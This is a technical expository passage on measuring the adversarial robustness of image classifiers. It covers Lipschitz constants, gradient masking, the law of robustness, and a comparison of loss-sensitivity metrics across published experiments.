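The gradient at the input makes the classifier with weights ten times as large look almost 600 times less sensitive than the original. Someone who treated that gradient as the Lipschitz constant would conclude that the prediction was safe up to a distance of about 760. Shrinking the weights also lowers the gradient, and no value of c can raise it above 0.557. The original classifier therefore looks close to the worst in the family, although all of them are equally robust.

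The steepest slope in the ball can reveal how sensitive the enlarged classifier's loss is. The gradient norm of that loss is 20/(1 + e^(10g)), where g is the original score. It is tiny at g = 1 but rises to 10 at the decision boundary, where g = 0. A ball that stops short of the boundary can miss this rise. In a ball of radius 0.25, g stays at or above 0.5, and the steepest slope is 0.13 for the enlarged classifier and 0.76 for the original, so the enlarged one still looks safer.

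Even the steepest slope is misleading for the classifier with the shrunken weights, since it is only 0.01 throughout the ball. The problem is visible in the starting loss, which is 0.688 and so needs to rise by only 0.005 to reach 0.693. At a slope of 0.01, that takes a distance of 0.5.

Something similar can happen in real networks. In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and with mean squared error. Both versions classified about 93% of the unperturbed test images correctly. Saito and Roy then attacked both networks by following the gradient of the loss in 40 small steps, shifting each pixel value by up to 0.1. Accuracy fell to 4% for the network trained with cross-entropy and to 61% for the one trained with squared error. They took the higher accuracy as a sign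 of greater robustness.

Their other results point to *gradient masking*, in which the gradients stop being informative but the decisions do not become correspondingly more robust. A cruder gradient attack, with ten larger steps and the same limit of 0.1, reduced the squared-error network's accuracy to 24%. The network's true robust accuracy at that limit therefore cannot exceed 24%, and most of the 61% came from a search that got stuck. DeepFool, which seeks the nearest decision boundary instead of a high loss, reduced accuracy to 6%, but it has no size limit, so this result alone does not show that the boundary was close.

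The remedy is to divide the margin by the slope of the scores. Rescaling multiplies both by c, so their ratio stays at 10/20 = 1/2 = 0.01/0.02, which is the distance to the boundary. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives a version of this comparison that needs no Lipschitz constant and no assumptions about the classifier. If a perturbation flips the prediction, then the margin at the original input was at most √2 times the ℓ2 norm of the change in the scores. This is because the fall in the leading class's score and the rise in the new leader's score must add up to at least the margin, and two such changes a and b add up to at most √2 × √(a² + b²). In the linear example, the nearest flip moves the scores from (0.5, −0.5) to (0, 0). This change has norm 1/√2, and √2 times that is exactly the margin of 1.

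### Constant and confidently wrong classifiers

A classifier that ignores its input and gives ten classes equal scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero. No attack can change its prediction, but it is right for only one class in ten. Its cross-entropy loss is log 10 ≈ 2.3 on every input, so it does not meet the condition that the loss start low. Ranking models by Lipschitz constant alone would place this classifier above every useful one.

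A model's prediction can also be stable but wrong. At the misclassified input with g = −10 from the earlier example, the linear classifier's prediction stays the same for every perturbation smaller than 5. Whether the loss is insensitive there depends on which loss is used. The 0–1 loss equals 1 throughout this region, so its slope is zero. The cross-entropy loss has a slope of almost exactly 2, its maximum, because it grows in proportion to the gap between the scores. The cross-entropy slope can therefore reveal confident mistakes that the 0–1 slope cannot, unless the scores barely change with the input. With the weights multiplied by 0.01, the same input has a cross-entropy loss of 0.744 and a slope of only 0.0105.

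Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate has the same limitation. It proves that a prediction is stable, but a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays wrong throughout the certified ball. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of use, and no existing method comes close to that. The usual solution is to measure correctness and stability together on labelled test data, by counting only the inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose prediction no perturbation of a stated size can change. On ten equally common classes, the constant classifier then scores 10% at every radius. The average worst-case loss over the ball also reflects both, because a high loss on the unperturbed input counts against the model even if the slope is zero.

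### Changes that alter the true label

The inequality evaluates the loss with the original label y throughout the ball. If the true label changes somewhere inside the ball, a model that correctly predicts the new label gets a higher loss there than one that still predicts y. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) avoids this problem by counting a perturbation as adversarial only if it leaves the true label unchanged, a condition that cannot be checked with a norm.

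Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that deep networks are both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. They could alter the class-specific content of almost any image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or in ImageNet without changing the network's hidden activations. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, then reported that training for robustness within a norm ball makes models more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

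*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured how often small changes to MNIST images change the digit people see. For each test digit, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it within a fixed limit per pixel. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37% of its images and the hand edits on 88%.

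They gave these images to a network proven to classify at least 87% of the test set correctly under any such perturbation. On the program's 100 images, the network returned the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof. It agreed with the human labels on only 63% of those images and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is mathematically correct, but some of the perturbations it covers turn an image into a different digit.

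A limit of 0.4 is very generous, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey. But the problem also occurs at smaller limits. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to withstand perturbations below 0.1 were more vulnerable to label-changing edits than undefended models. The problem also appears at 8/255, the radius most CIFAR-10 research uses. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best network, which kept 74% accuracy, and estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. People would therefore reach only about 90% on this test. The estimate comes from a small study, so the figure is uncertain.

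Choosing the distance carefully helps only up to a point. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With an aligned distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input correctly, by picking the class of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the original task. With any other distance, some inputs have no ideal radius, because a small radius excludes some harmless changes and a larger one includes changes that should alter the model's prediction. In practice, people choose a radius small enough to preserve nearly all labels, so the resulting guarantee does not cover larger harmless changes, such as shifting the whole image by a few pixels.

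### The law of robustness

Even where insensitivity is desirable, it may reduce accuracy. In *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020) looked for the function with the lowest expected loss among all functions whose Lipschitz constant is below a given limit. They showed that any desired level of performance requires a minimum Lipschitz constant, which depends only on the loss function and the data. Below that minimum, a model can become less sensitive only by becoming less accurate. The minimum need not be high for image classification, because images of different classes usually lie far apart compared with the size of the perturbations.

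That trade-off applies to models of any size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. Their theorem makes three main assumptions about n training examples with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1:

- *Noisy labels.* The input does not fully determine the label. The variance that remains, σ², is the noise level.
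- *Bounded parameters.* The model has p parameters, whose sizes grow at most polynomially with n and d, and its output varies smoothly with them.
- *Isoperimetry.* Any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the data distribution. The probability that it differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property.

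Suppose the mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by some amount a, which means that the model has fitted part of the noise. Then, with high probability over the training data, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

(a/σ) × √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The labels fix the scale of the output, so nobody can get around this bound by shrinking the weights.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are random signs and a function f must match all of them.

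1. About half of the training inputs need f = 1 and the other half need f = −1. If f has Lipschitz constant L, isoperimetry implies that at least one of these values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. The labels are independent, so f fits all n of them with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p bounded parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
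4. This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

For example, suppose there are 50,000 training examples with 1,000 input dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with 50,000 parameters can fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least about √1,000, or 32. With 500,000 parameters the bound is 10, and it only falls to 1 at 50 million. Lowering the bound to 1 therefore requires d = 1,000 times as many parameters as fitting the labels alone.

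The bound is nearly the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that puts a smooth bump of the right height on each training input and is zero elsewhere. It needs n(d + 1) parameters to store every input with its label, and its Lipschitz constant stays bounded as n and d grow. But it returns zero for almost any new input, so it is useless for prediction. The law concerns only how smoothly a model can fit its training data, so a model that satisfies it may still generalise badly.

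Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. The images have 784 pixels, but their effective dimension is probably much lower. With 60,000 images and a dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, they estimated that the law requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about one billion.

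### Weaker assumptions and what remains of the law

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption and proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region. Without the factor d, the bound no longer rules out a smooth fit with about n parameters. They note that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 images robustly, whereas nd is about 150 million counting every pixel value. This does not refute Bubeck and Sellke, who expect the effective dimension to matter. The weaker lower bound also does not prove that n parameters are enough.

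Wu and his co-authors also proved a lower bound of order n^(1/d) that applies to models of any size. The bound matters only when the number of examples, n, is exponential in the dimension, d. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, such as inputs whose coordinates independently follow a Laplace distribution. The original rate still holds, but only for models with up to roughly 16 parameters per training example, or fewer as the logarithmic term in Peter's condition grows. For much larger models, the bound falls to about n√d/p, and Peter constructs data for which this weakening actually occurs. A smooth fit might then need only about n√d parameters, which is 1.6 million instead of 50 million in the example with 1,000 dimensions.

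The limit on parameter size also matters, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that two-layer networks have no such exception if the activation function is piecewise linear, such as ReLU. A network with m hidden units must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, however large its weights are. Each hidden unit bends the function along a hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change its slope by at most 2L at a bend, so a small L limits every bend even if the weights are huge.

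Adding parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on random-feature models, which train only their last layer. In their setting, these models are not robust at any size, while another type of model reaches the law's bound once p is about nd.

The law is also weaker evidence against small models than it first appears, because it concerns the global Lipschitz constant. A small model that fits noisy labels must be steep somewhere, but the steep places could be far from any input that matters. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data perfectly while its squared gradient norm, averaged over the data distribution, is exponentially small, so that almost every input drawn from that distribution lies in a flat region.

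## Measuring loss sensitivity with sampled perturbations

Bubeck and Sellke's law limits how smooth a model can be over all inputs. Someone choosing between two trained networks needs a measure of each network's smoothness near realistic inputs. They can get one with little compute by perturbing some test inputs, recording how much the loss changes, and combining the results into a score. Researchers have proposed several such scores, which differ in the perturbations they use, the norm they divide by, and whether they take a mean or a maximum. These choices affect the size of the score and sometimes which of two models scores better.

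### ε-empirical noise insensitivity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, introduced a training method that adds adversarial noise to a network's hidden layers. To evaluate it, they wanted a measure that covers ordinary image corruption, such as blur, as well as attacks. They started from Xu and Mannor's idea that similar examples should have similar errors and turned it into a procedure called *ε-empirical noise insensitivity*:

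1. Pick N clean images x_i at random, along with their true labels.
2. Make M polluted copies μ_ij of each image, using an attack, Gaussian noise, blur or some other method. No copy may be further than ε from its original in the ℓ∞ norm.
3. For each copy, divide the absolute change in the loss by the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation.
4. Average all the ratios.

As a formula, this is

I(ε) = (1/(NM)) Σ_i Σ_j |loss(x_i) − loss(μ_ij)| / ‖x_i − μ_ij‖_∞,

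where both losses use the label of the clean image. The name is misleading, because a high value means that the loss is *sensitive* to noise. The more robust model is the one with the lower "insensitivity".

This formula has little in common with Xu and Mannor's definition. Their ε is the largest difference in loss between a training example and any possible example in the same cell, whereas here ε is the radius of the perturbation ball. The new measure also uses a few perturbed copies instead of every possible example in the cell, and takes an average instead of the largest difference. A low score therefore does not mean that Xu and Mannor's generalisation bound applies to the model.

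The score can be far smaller than the local Lipschitz constant, although Liu and colleagues present it as a measure from a Lipschitz point of view. Each ratio is a slope between two points of the ball, so the constant is at least as large as the largest ratio, while the score is the average. If 99 copies give a ratio of 1 and one copy gives 1,000, the score is about 11, but the Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000. Because the score uses the absolute change in loss, a perturbation that lowers the loss counts as much as one that raises it.

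In their experiment, Liu and colleagues took 100 clean images and made ten polluted copies of each with every method, which gives 1,000 ratios per method. They plotted separate curves for two attacks and two kinds of noise:

- the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss;
- Step-LL, a similar single step towards the class that the model considers least likely;
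- Gaussian noise;
- shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in poor light.

The network trained with their own method had the lowest score in most cases.

The results for accuracy under attack are less favourable. Liu and colleagues also attacked VGG-16 networks (a standard 16-layer design) on CIFAR-10 using *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the perturbation ball after any step that leaves it. With a limit of 8 grey levels per pixel, their network kept 28.9% accuracy, while a network trained on PGD examples, the usual form of *adversarial training*, kept 41.4%. Their network did better than the adversarially trained one under two other attacks, scoring 48.1% to 42.4% on one and 43.5% to 41.9% on the other. But its robust accuracy can be no higher than the 28.9% it kept under PGD, which found errors on most images despite the network's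 low average slope.

### Noise and attacks measure different norms

The linear classifier with 10,000 weights of 0.02 shows how much the score depends on the perturbations. At the chosen input, the loss changes by 0.269 × 0.02 = 0.00538 per unit of change in any one coordinate. Suppose every perturbation moves each coordinate up or down by the same tiny amount, so perturbations differ only in their signs.

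- *Random signs.* Most of the changes cancel. The sum of 10,000 random signs has an average absolute value of about 80, so the mean ratio is 0.00538 × 80 = 0.43.
- *Gradient signs.* FGSM lowers every coordinate, so all 10,000 changes add up. The ratio is 0.00538 × 10,000 = 54.
- *An even mixture.* The score is about 27, which describes neither the noise nor the attack.

The first two numbers correspond to different norms of the same loss gradient. A tiny gradient-sign step gives the ℓ1 norm, which is the dual norm for ℓ∞ perturbations. Random signs give about 0.8 times the ℓ2 norm, provided that the gradient isn't dominated by a few coordinates. Here the ℓ2 norm is 0.538, so random signs give about 0.43.

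Gaussian noise gives an even lower ratio because the formula divides by the largest change to any single coordinate. Among 10,000 Gaussian changes, the largest is typically about four times the standard deviation, so the ratio is about 0.11, a quarter of the value for random signs.

The mixture can also affect which of two models looks more robust. We can compare the usual classifier with a sparse one that has 100 weights of 0.5 and 9,900 weights of zero, at an input where its score g is also 1.

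| | Usual classifier | Sparse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for random signs | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| Ratio for gradient signs | 54 | 13 |
| Distance to the boundary, ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Distance to the boundary, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The usual classifier gets the better score when all the perturbations use random signs, but the sparse classifier does once attacks make up more than about 1.6% of them. Neither ranking is wrong, since the sparse classifier is more robust to ℓ∞ perturbations and less robust to ℓ2 ones. But readers can't tell from a single averaged score which comparison it reflects.

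Real networks show a similar conflict between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions. Liu and colleagues measured how often predictions change from one frame to the next as the corruption of an image varies gradually. The network trained on PGD examples changed its prediction 22% more often than the undefended network, although the undefended one had 0% accuracy under PGD. A test set made up mostly of corruptions could therefore favour the undefended network.

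The measured sensitivity also depends on the perturbation size ε. In the linear example, a gradient-sign attack gives a ratio of 58 at ε = 0.001, 76 at ε = 0.005, where the attack just reaches the decision boundary, and 100 at ε = 0.01. The loss gets steeper towards the boundary and beyond, so a larger ε makes the same model look more sensitive.

### Other measures of sensitivity

The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* is an open-source Python library that originated at IBM. In its manual, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, define *loss sensitivity* as

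(1/n) Σ ‖∇loss(x_i, y_i)‖₂,

the mean ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient at the test inputs. The measure involves no perturbed copies, so nobody has to choose a mixture.

Descriptions of this measure differ on which gradient it uses. The text beside the formula refers to gradients of the scores, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's reference documentation for *art.metrics* refers to gradients of "the prediction". However, the documented function requires true labels and a classifier that can supply loss gradients, which is consistent with the formula's use of the loss gradient. Loss and score gradients can differ widely when the model is confident. Nicolae and colleagues also describe the measure as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, but a mean over separate inputs is generally lower than the steepest slope. The toolbox also includes CLEVER, a score designed to estimate the steepest slope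 from samples.

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, take the largest gradient norm over the test set instead of the mean. They measure the gradient in the dual of the norm used for the attack, and note that the maximum is a lower bound on the global Lipschitz constant of the loss. During training, they add a penalty proportional to the largest gradient norm in each batch.

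Another option is to search each ball for a steep slope instead of looking only at its centre. The *empirical Lipschitz constant* comes from Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

(1/n) Σ_i max ‖f(x_i) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x_i − x′‖_∞,

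where f lists all the scores and x′ ranges over the perturbation ball around x_i. In place of the true maximum, they use the point that 20 steps of PGD find. The attack looks for a high loss and not for a steep slope. The result is therefore a lower bound on the average maximum, despite the word "constant" in the name.

Huang and colleagues also report *perturbation stability*, the share of test inputs whose predicted class stays the same under every perturbation in the ball. This share includes incorrect predictions, so comparing it with clean accuracy helps to show whether a gain in robust accuracy comes from more stable predictions or from more correct ones. Measuring it with an attack gives an upper bound, because the attack can miss perturbations that change the predicted class.

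| Measure | Function | Norm | Perturbations | Aggregation | Linear example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-empirical noise insensitivity | Loss | ℓ∞ size of the perturbation | Attacks, noise, corruptions | Mean of all ratios | 0.43 to 54 for tiny sign perturbations |
| Toolbox loss sensitivity | Loss | ℓ2 norm of the gradient | None | Mean over inputs | 0.54 |
| Finlay and colleagues' largest gradient | Loss | Dual norm of the gradient | None | Maximum over inputs | 0.54 for ℓ2, 54 for ℓ∞ |
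| Empirical Lipschitz constant | All scores | ℓ1 change in scores per ℓ∞ change in input | PGD | Maximum in each ball, then mean over inputs | 200 |
| Perturbation stability | Predicted class | ℓ∞ in Huang and colleagues' tests | PGD | Share of inputs | 100% below 0.005, 0% above |

The last column applies only to the chosen input. The value of 200 uses the scores g/2 and −g/2, whose absolute changes add up to the change in g. Unlike the loss-based values, it is the same for every input and perturbation size, because this classifier's scores are linear. But it still changes if the weights are rescaled.

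### Gradient norms and the distance to an attack

Some of these measures do track measured robustness when the networks are similar. Finlay and colleagues trained four ResNeXt-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and used PGD to find the median ℓ2 distance at which an attack succeeds. The largest loss gradient fell from 85.2 for the undefended network to 35.8, 32.1 and 9.2 for increasingly defended ones, while the median distance rose from 0.09 to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.56. Both measures give the same order of robustness, but the gradient fell by a factor of about nine while the distance rose by a factor of about six.

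The most robust of these networks also had an extra tanh layer that limited the size of its scores. Such a layer can lower the loss gradient without moving the decision boundary and can hinder gradient attacks, which gives some reason to doubt the sixfold gain. Finlay and colleagues partly address this by testing seven attacks, including one that uses no gradients. PGD found the nearest misclassified inputs in the ℓ2 norm on every model. On CIFAR-100, the ranking by gradient did not fully match the ranking by median distance, since the network with the second-smallest gradient came third in distance.

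A follow-up, *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018), tests the idea more severely with six networks on CIFAR-10. It varies the strength of two penalties, one on the mean gradient norm and one on the largest, and reports both norms alongside the median ℓ2 distance.

| Training | Largest loss gradient | Mean loss gradient | Median distance | Mean gradient × distance |
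|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.21 | 1.90 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| FGSM training | 35.77 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Mean penalty 0.01 | 32.13 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Mean penalty 0.01, maximum penalty 0.1 | 4.10 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Mean penalty 0.1, maximum penalty 0.1 | 31.96 | 1.19 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Mean penalty 0.1, maximum penalty 1 | 18.53 | 1.02 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The network with by far the smallest maximum, 4.10, is clearly less robust than the two below it. The mean ranks the networks less accurately, placing the one with a median distance of 0.48 ahead of only the undefended network. Across the six networks, the rank correlation with the median distance is 0.83 for the maximum and 0.37 for the mean, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Six networks are too few to show that the maximum is better in general, but they do show that neither measure ranks models reliably.

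Finlay and colleagues conclude from their tables that the median distance is inversely proportional to the mean gradient norm. If so, the product of the two, shown in the last column, should be roughly constant. It is for the first four networks, which all misclassify about 4% of the clean images. The product also stays between 0.23 and 0.27 for four networks on CIFAR-100. But it is about three times as large for the two CIFAR-10 networks with the stronger penalty, which misclassify 5.4% and 6.0%. The relation is therefore useful for comparing similar networks, but it fails for networks that differ more, where a comparison would be most interesting.

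They also derive an approximation that suggests why the relation holds when it does. If the loss rose in a straight line from the input, a successful attack would need a distance of

(ℓ₀ − loss(x)) / ‖∇loss(x)‖,

where ℓ₀ is the smallest loss at which the model makes an error. For networks with similar starting losses, only the gradient in the denominator would matter. In the linear example, ℓ₀ is 0.693 and the formula gives 0.38/0.538 = 0.71. The true distance is 0.5, because the loss curves upwards on the way to the boundary. The amount of curvature may well differ between lightly and heavily penalised networks, and so may their confidence, which affects both the numerator and the denominator.

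The steepest places usually lie away from the test images. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient over the training data can be "a gross underestimate" of the Lipschitz constant. In another experiment, they tried to detect attacks by flagging any image at which the gradient norm of the model's output exceeded 2.45. This flagged 6% of the clean test images but 96% of those that PGD had altered, so PGD had moved nearly all of them into steeper regions. A measure computed only on clean images misses those regions. An attacker who also tried to keep the gradient small evaded detection 78% of the time, although this raised the median distance from 0.31 to 0.81.

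### Random directions and the decision boundary

Liu and colleagues also proposed *empirical boundary distance*, which estimates how far images lie from the decision boundary. The method follows random orthogonal directions from each image, 1,000 in their experiment, until the prediction changes. It takes the shortest distance for each image and averages over the images. Their own network scored highest at 47.4, compared with 42.2 for the network trained on PGD examples and 29.5 for the undefended one. The noise insensitivity score also ranked their network above the PGD-trained one, even though the PGD-trained network kept more accuracy under PGD.

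Sampling random directions is a poor way to find a nearby boundary in many dimensions. In the linear example, the boundary is only 0.5 away, but the shortest ℓ2 distance to it along 1,000 random directions is typically about 15, because even the best-aligned of those directions is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) combines 23 measures, including both of Liu and colleagues' scores. It uses the noise insensitivity formula unchanged and reports those results in supplementary material. It measures boundary distance in two ways, along random directions and by counting the steps an iterative attack needs to change the prediction. The two versions give sharply different results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

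| Training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD | Distance along random directions | Attack steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| PGD adversarial training | 5.5% | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| TRADES | 4.4% | 26.1 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 0.4% | 45.2 | 3.0 |

TRADES and adversarial logit pairing are variants of adversarial training that also penalise differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Along random directions, the two networks that keep the most accuracy under attack appear closest to the decision boundary, and so less robust than the undefended network. Counting attack steps corrects this, but still ranks TRADES well above PGD training, which had slightly higher accuracy. All four accuracies are very low, so the comparison between the two best networks is weak evidence.

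The random directions did better on CIFAR-10, where the undefended ResNet-18 had a boundary distance of 3.5, compared with 9.0 to 10.0 for four defended networks. The network with the highest accuracy under attack also had the largest distance. Guo and colleagues conclude that one type of test is not enough, and they recommend attacks in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, together with corruptions and gradient-free attacks. A gradient-free attack can reveal gradient masking, which would otherwise lower the noise insensitivity score as well.

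### Class separation and local slopes

A low slope is useful only if a model can have one and still be accurate. Yang and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the classes are far enough apart. They call data *r-separated* if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. The proof constructs a classifier:

1. For each class k, let f_k(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible input of that class, divided by r. Predict the class for which f_k is smallest.
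2. A distance to a set changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so each f_k has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
3. At an input whose true class is y, f_y is 0 and every other f_k is at least 2.
4. A perturbation smaller than r changes each value by less than 1. So f_y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, and the prediction remains correct.

Yang and colleagues measured four image datasets and found them r-separated for an r much larger than the perturbations used in experiments. They also trained proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets. They conclude that, on such data, accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle.

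Finlay, Calder and colleagues give ℓ2 figures for the same kind of separation. They define the Lipschitz constant of a dataset as 1 divided by the smallest distance between two training images from different classes. This is the smallest slope that lets a function be 1 on one class and 0 on the others.

| Dataset | Lipschitz constant | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.417 | 2.40 |
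| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 0.626 | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.364 | 2.75 |
| CIFAR-100, without duplicate images | 1.245 | 0.80 |

For CIFAR-10, r is therefore about 1.37 on the training images, 15 times the median distance of 0.09 at which PGD fooled the undefended network. The largest slope that Finlay and colleagues measured for that network's output was 13.7, much steeper than the 0.364 that the training data require. For their most heavily defended network in the earlier paper, the largest measured slope was 1.32.

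The construction does not show how to train such a network, because it needs the distance to every possible input of a class, and we don't have all those inputs. If it uses only the training images, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training image and classifies photographs poorly. The distances in the table can also only shrink as a dataset grows. Duplicate images already had to be removed from CIFAR-100, because two identical images with different labels would be at distance zero.

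### Width and depth

Huang and colleagues used the empirical Lipschitz constant and perturbation stability to study the shape of a network. They started with WideResNet-34-10, an image classifier whose main part has three stages of five blocks of layers each. They adversarially trained 125 versions on CIFAR-10, with one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage and perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel value. They then tested each version with 20 steps of PGD at the same limit.

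Networks with more parameters were not reliably more robust. Some with about 20 million parameters were more robust than others with over 80 million, and networks of about 20 million differed in robustness by up to six percentage points. The best version had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages. It had half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th. All the top five had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

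Making the last stage narrower worked about as well as making it shallower. Both changes lowered the empirical Lipschitz constant and raised perturbation stability and accuracy under attack. Huang and colleagues link this to a theorem giving an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights. The bound grows with depth, and it also grows with width when the typical size of a weight stays the same. If weights shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, as they do under common initialisation schemes, the bound for layers of equal width no longer depends on width.

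Two of their results show that a lower empirical Lipschitz constant does not guarantee better accuracy under attack. Narrowing the *second* stage also reduced the constant for the whole network, but it improved neither stability nor accuracy, with or without an attack. When they scaled the width of their best design up and down, the smallest version had a much lower Lipschitz constant and better stability, but it was the least accurate under attack.

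| Width relative to the best design | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 4.27 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 1 | 17.05 | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 1.5 | 38.33 | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2 | 68.12 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The smallest network changes its predictions less often, but more of its predictions are wrong before any perturbation. This is a milder form of the problem with the constant classifier. Someone who selected a network by its Lipschitz score alone would choose the one in the first row.

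The benefit of the new shape also depends on the attack. At twice the width, the redesigned network kept 55.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.09% for a standard network of similar size, an advantage of 2.26 percentage points. Under AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, the advantage was only 0.85 points (50.03% against 49.18%).

### What to report with a score

Two sensitivity scores are comparable only if they were measured the same way. A difference in any of the following can outweigh a real difference between models.

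- *The function and its scale.* A score for the loss is not comparable with one for the class scores or probabilities. Rescaling a model's weights also changes the score.
- *The units of the input.* If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every slope is 255 times smaller. Liu and colleagues state their attack limits as 0.1 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, which implies two different scales.
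- *The number of input coordinates.* *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) argues that vulnerability grows with the square root of the input dimension, not in direct proportion as Goodfellow and his co-authors had predicted, because typical weights get smaller as the dimension grows. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 colour images would then raise the slope sevenfold. The paper proves this for untrained networks and finds that it also holds closely during training.
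- *The norms.* In the linear example, the choice of norm alone changes the size of the gradient a hundredfold.
- *The perturbations.* A report should give a separate score for each source, with its size and, for attacks, the number of steps and restarts. If it also gives a combined score, it should state the share of each source.
- *The inputs.* Misclassified images tend to have steep losses. In the linear example, an input with g = −10 gives a ratio of 200 under attack, almost four times the ratio at g = 1, so a report should say whether it includes such images.
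- *The aggregation and the sample size.* In Finlay and colleagues' undefended network, the mean gradient norm was 1.90 and the largest was 85.21. In a sample of 100 images, that one image would add 0.85 to the mean. A maximum has a different problem, because it can only rise as the sample grows, so two maxima are comparable only if they come from equally large samples.
- *Accuracy.* A report should give clean accuracy and accuracy under the strongest available attack for the same models, at the same radius.

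## Estimating the steepest slope from samples

An average over perturbed copies describes how sensitive a model typically is, but a safe radius depends on the steepest slope in the perturbation ball. The simplest way to estimate that slope from samples is to take the largest slope found among many random perturbations, though this estimate can be far too low in thousands of dimensions.

### Random directions in high dimension

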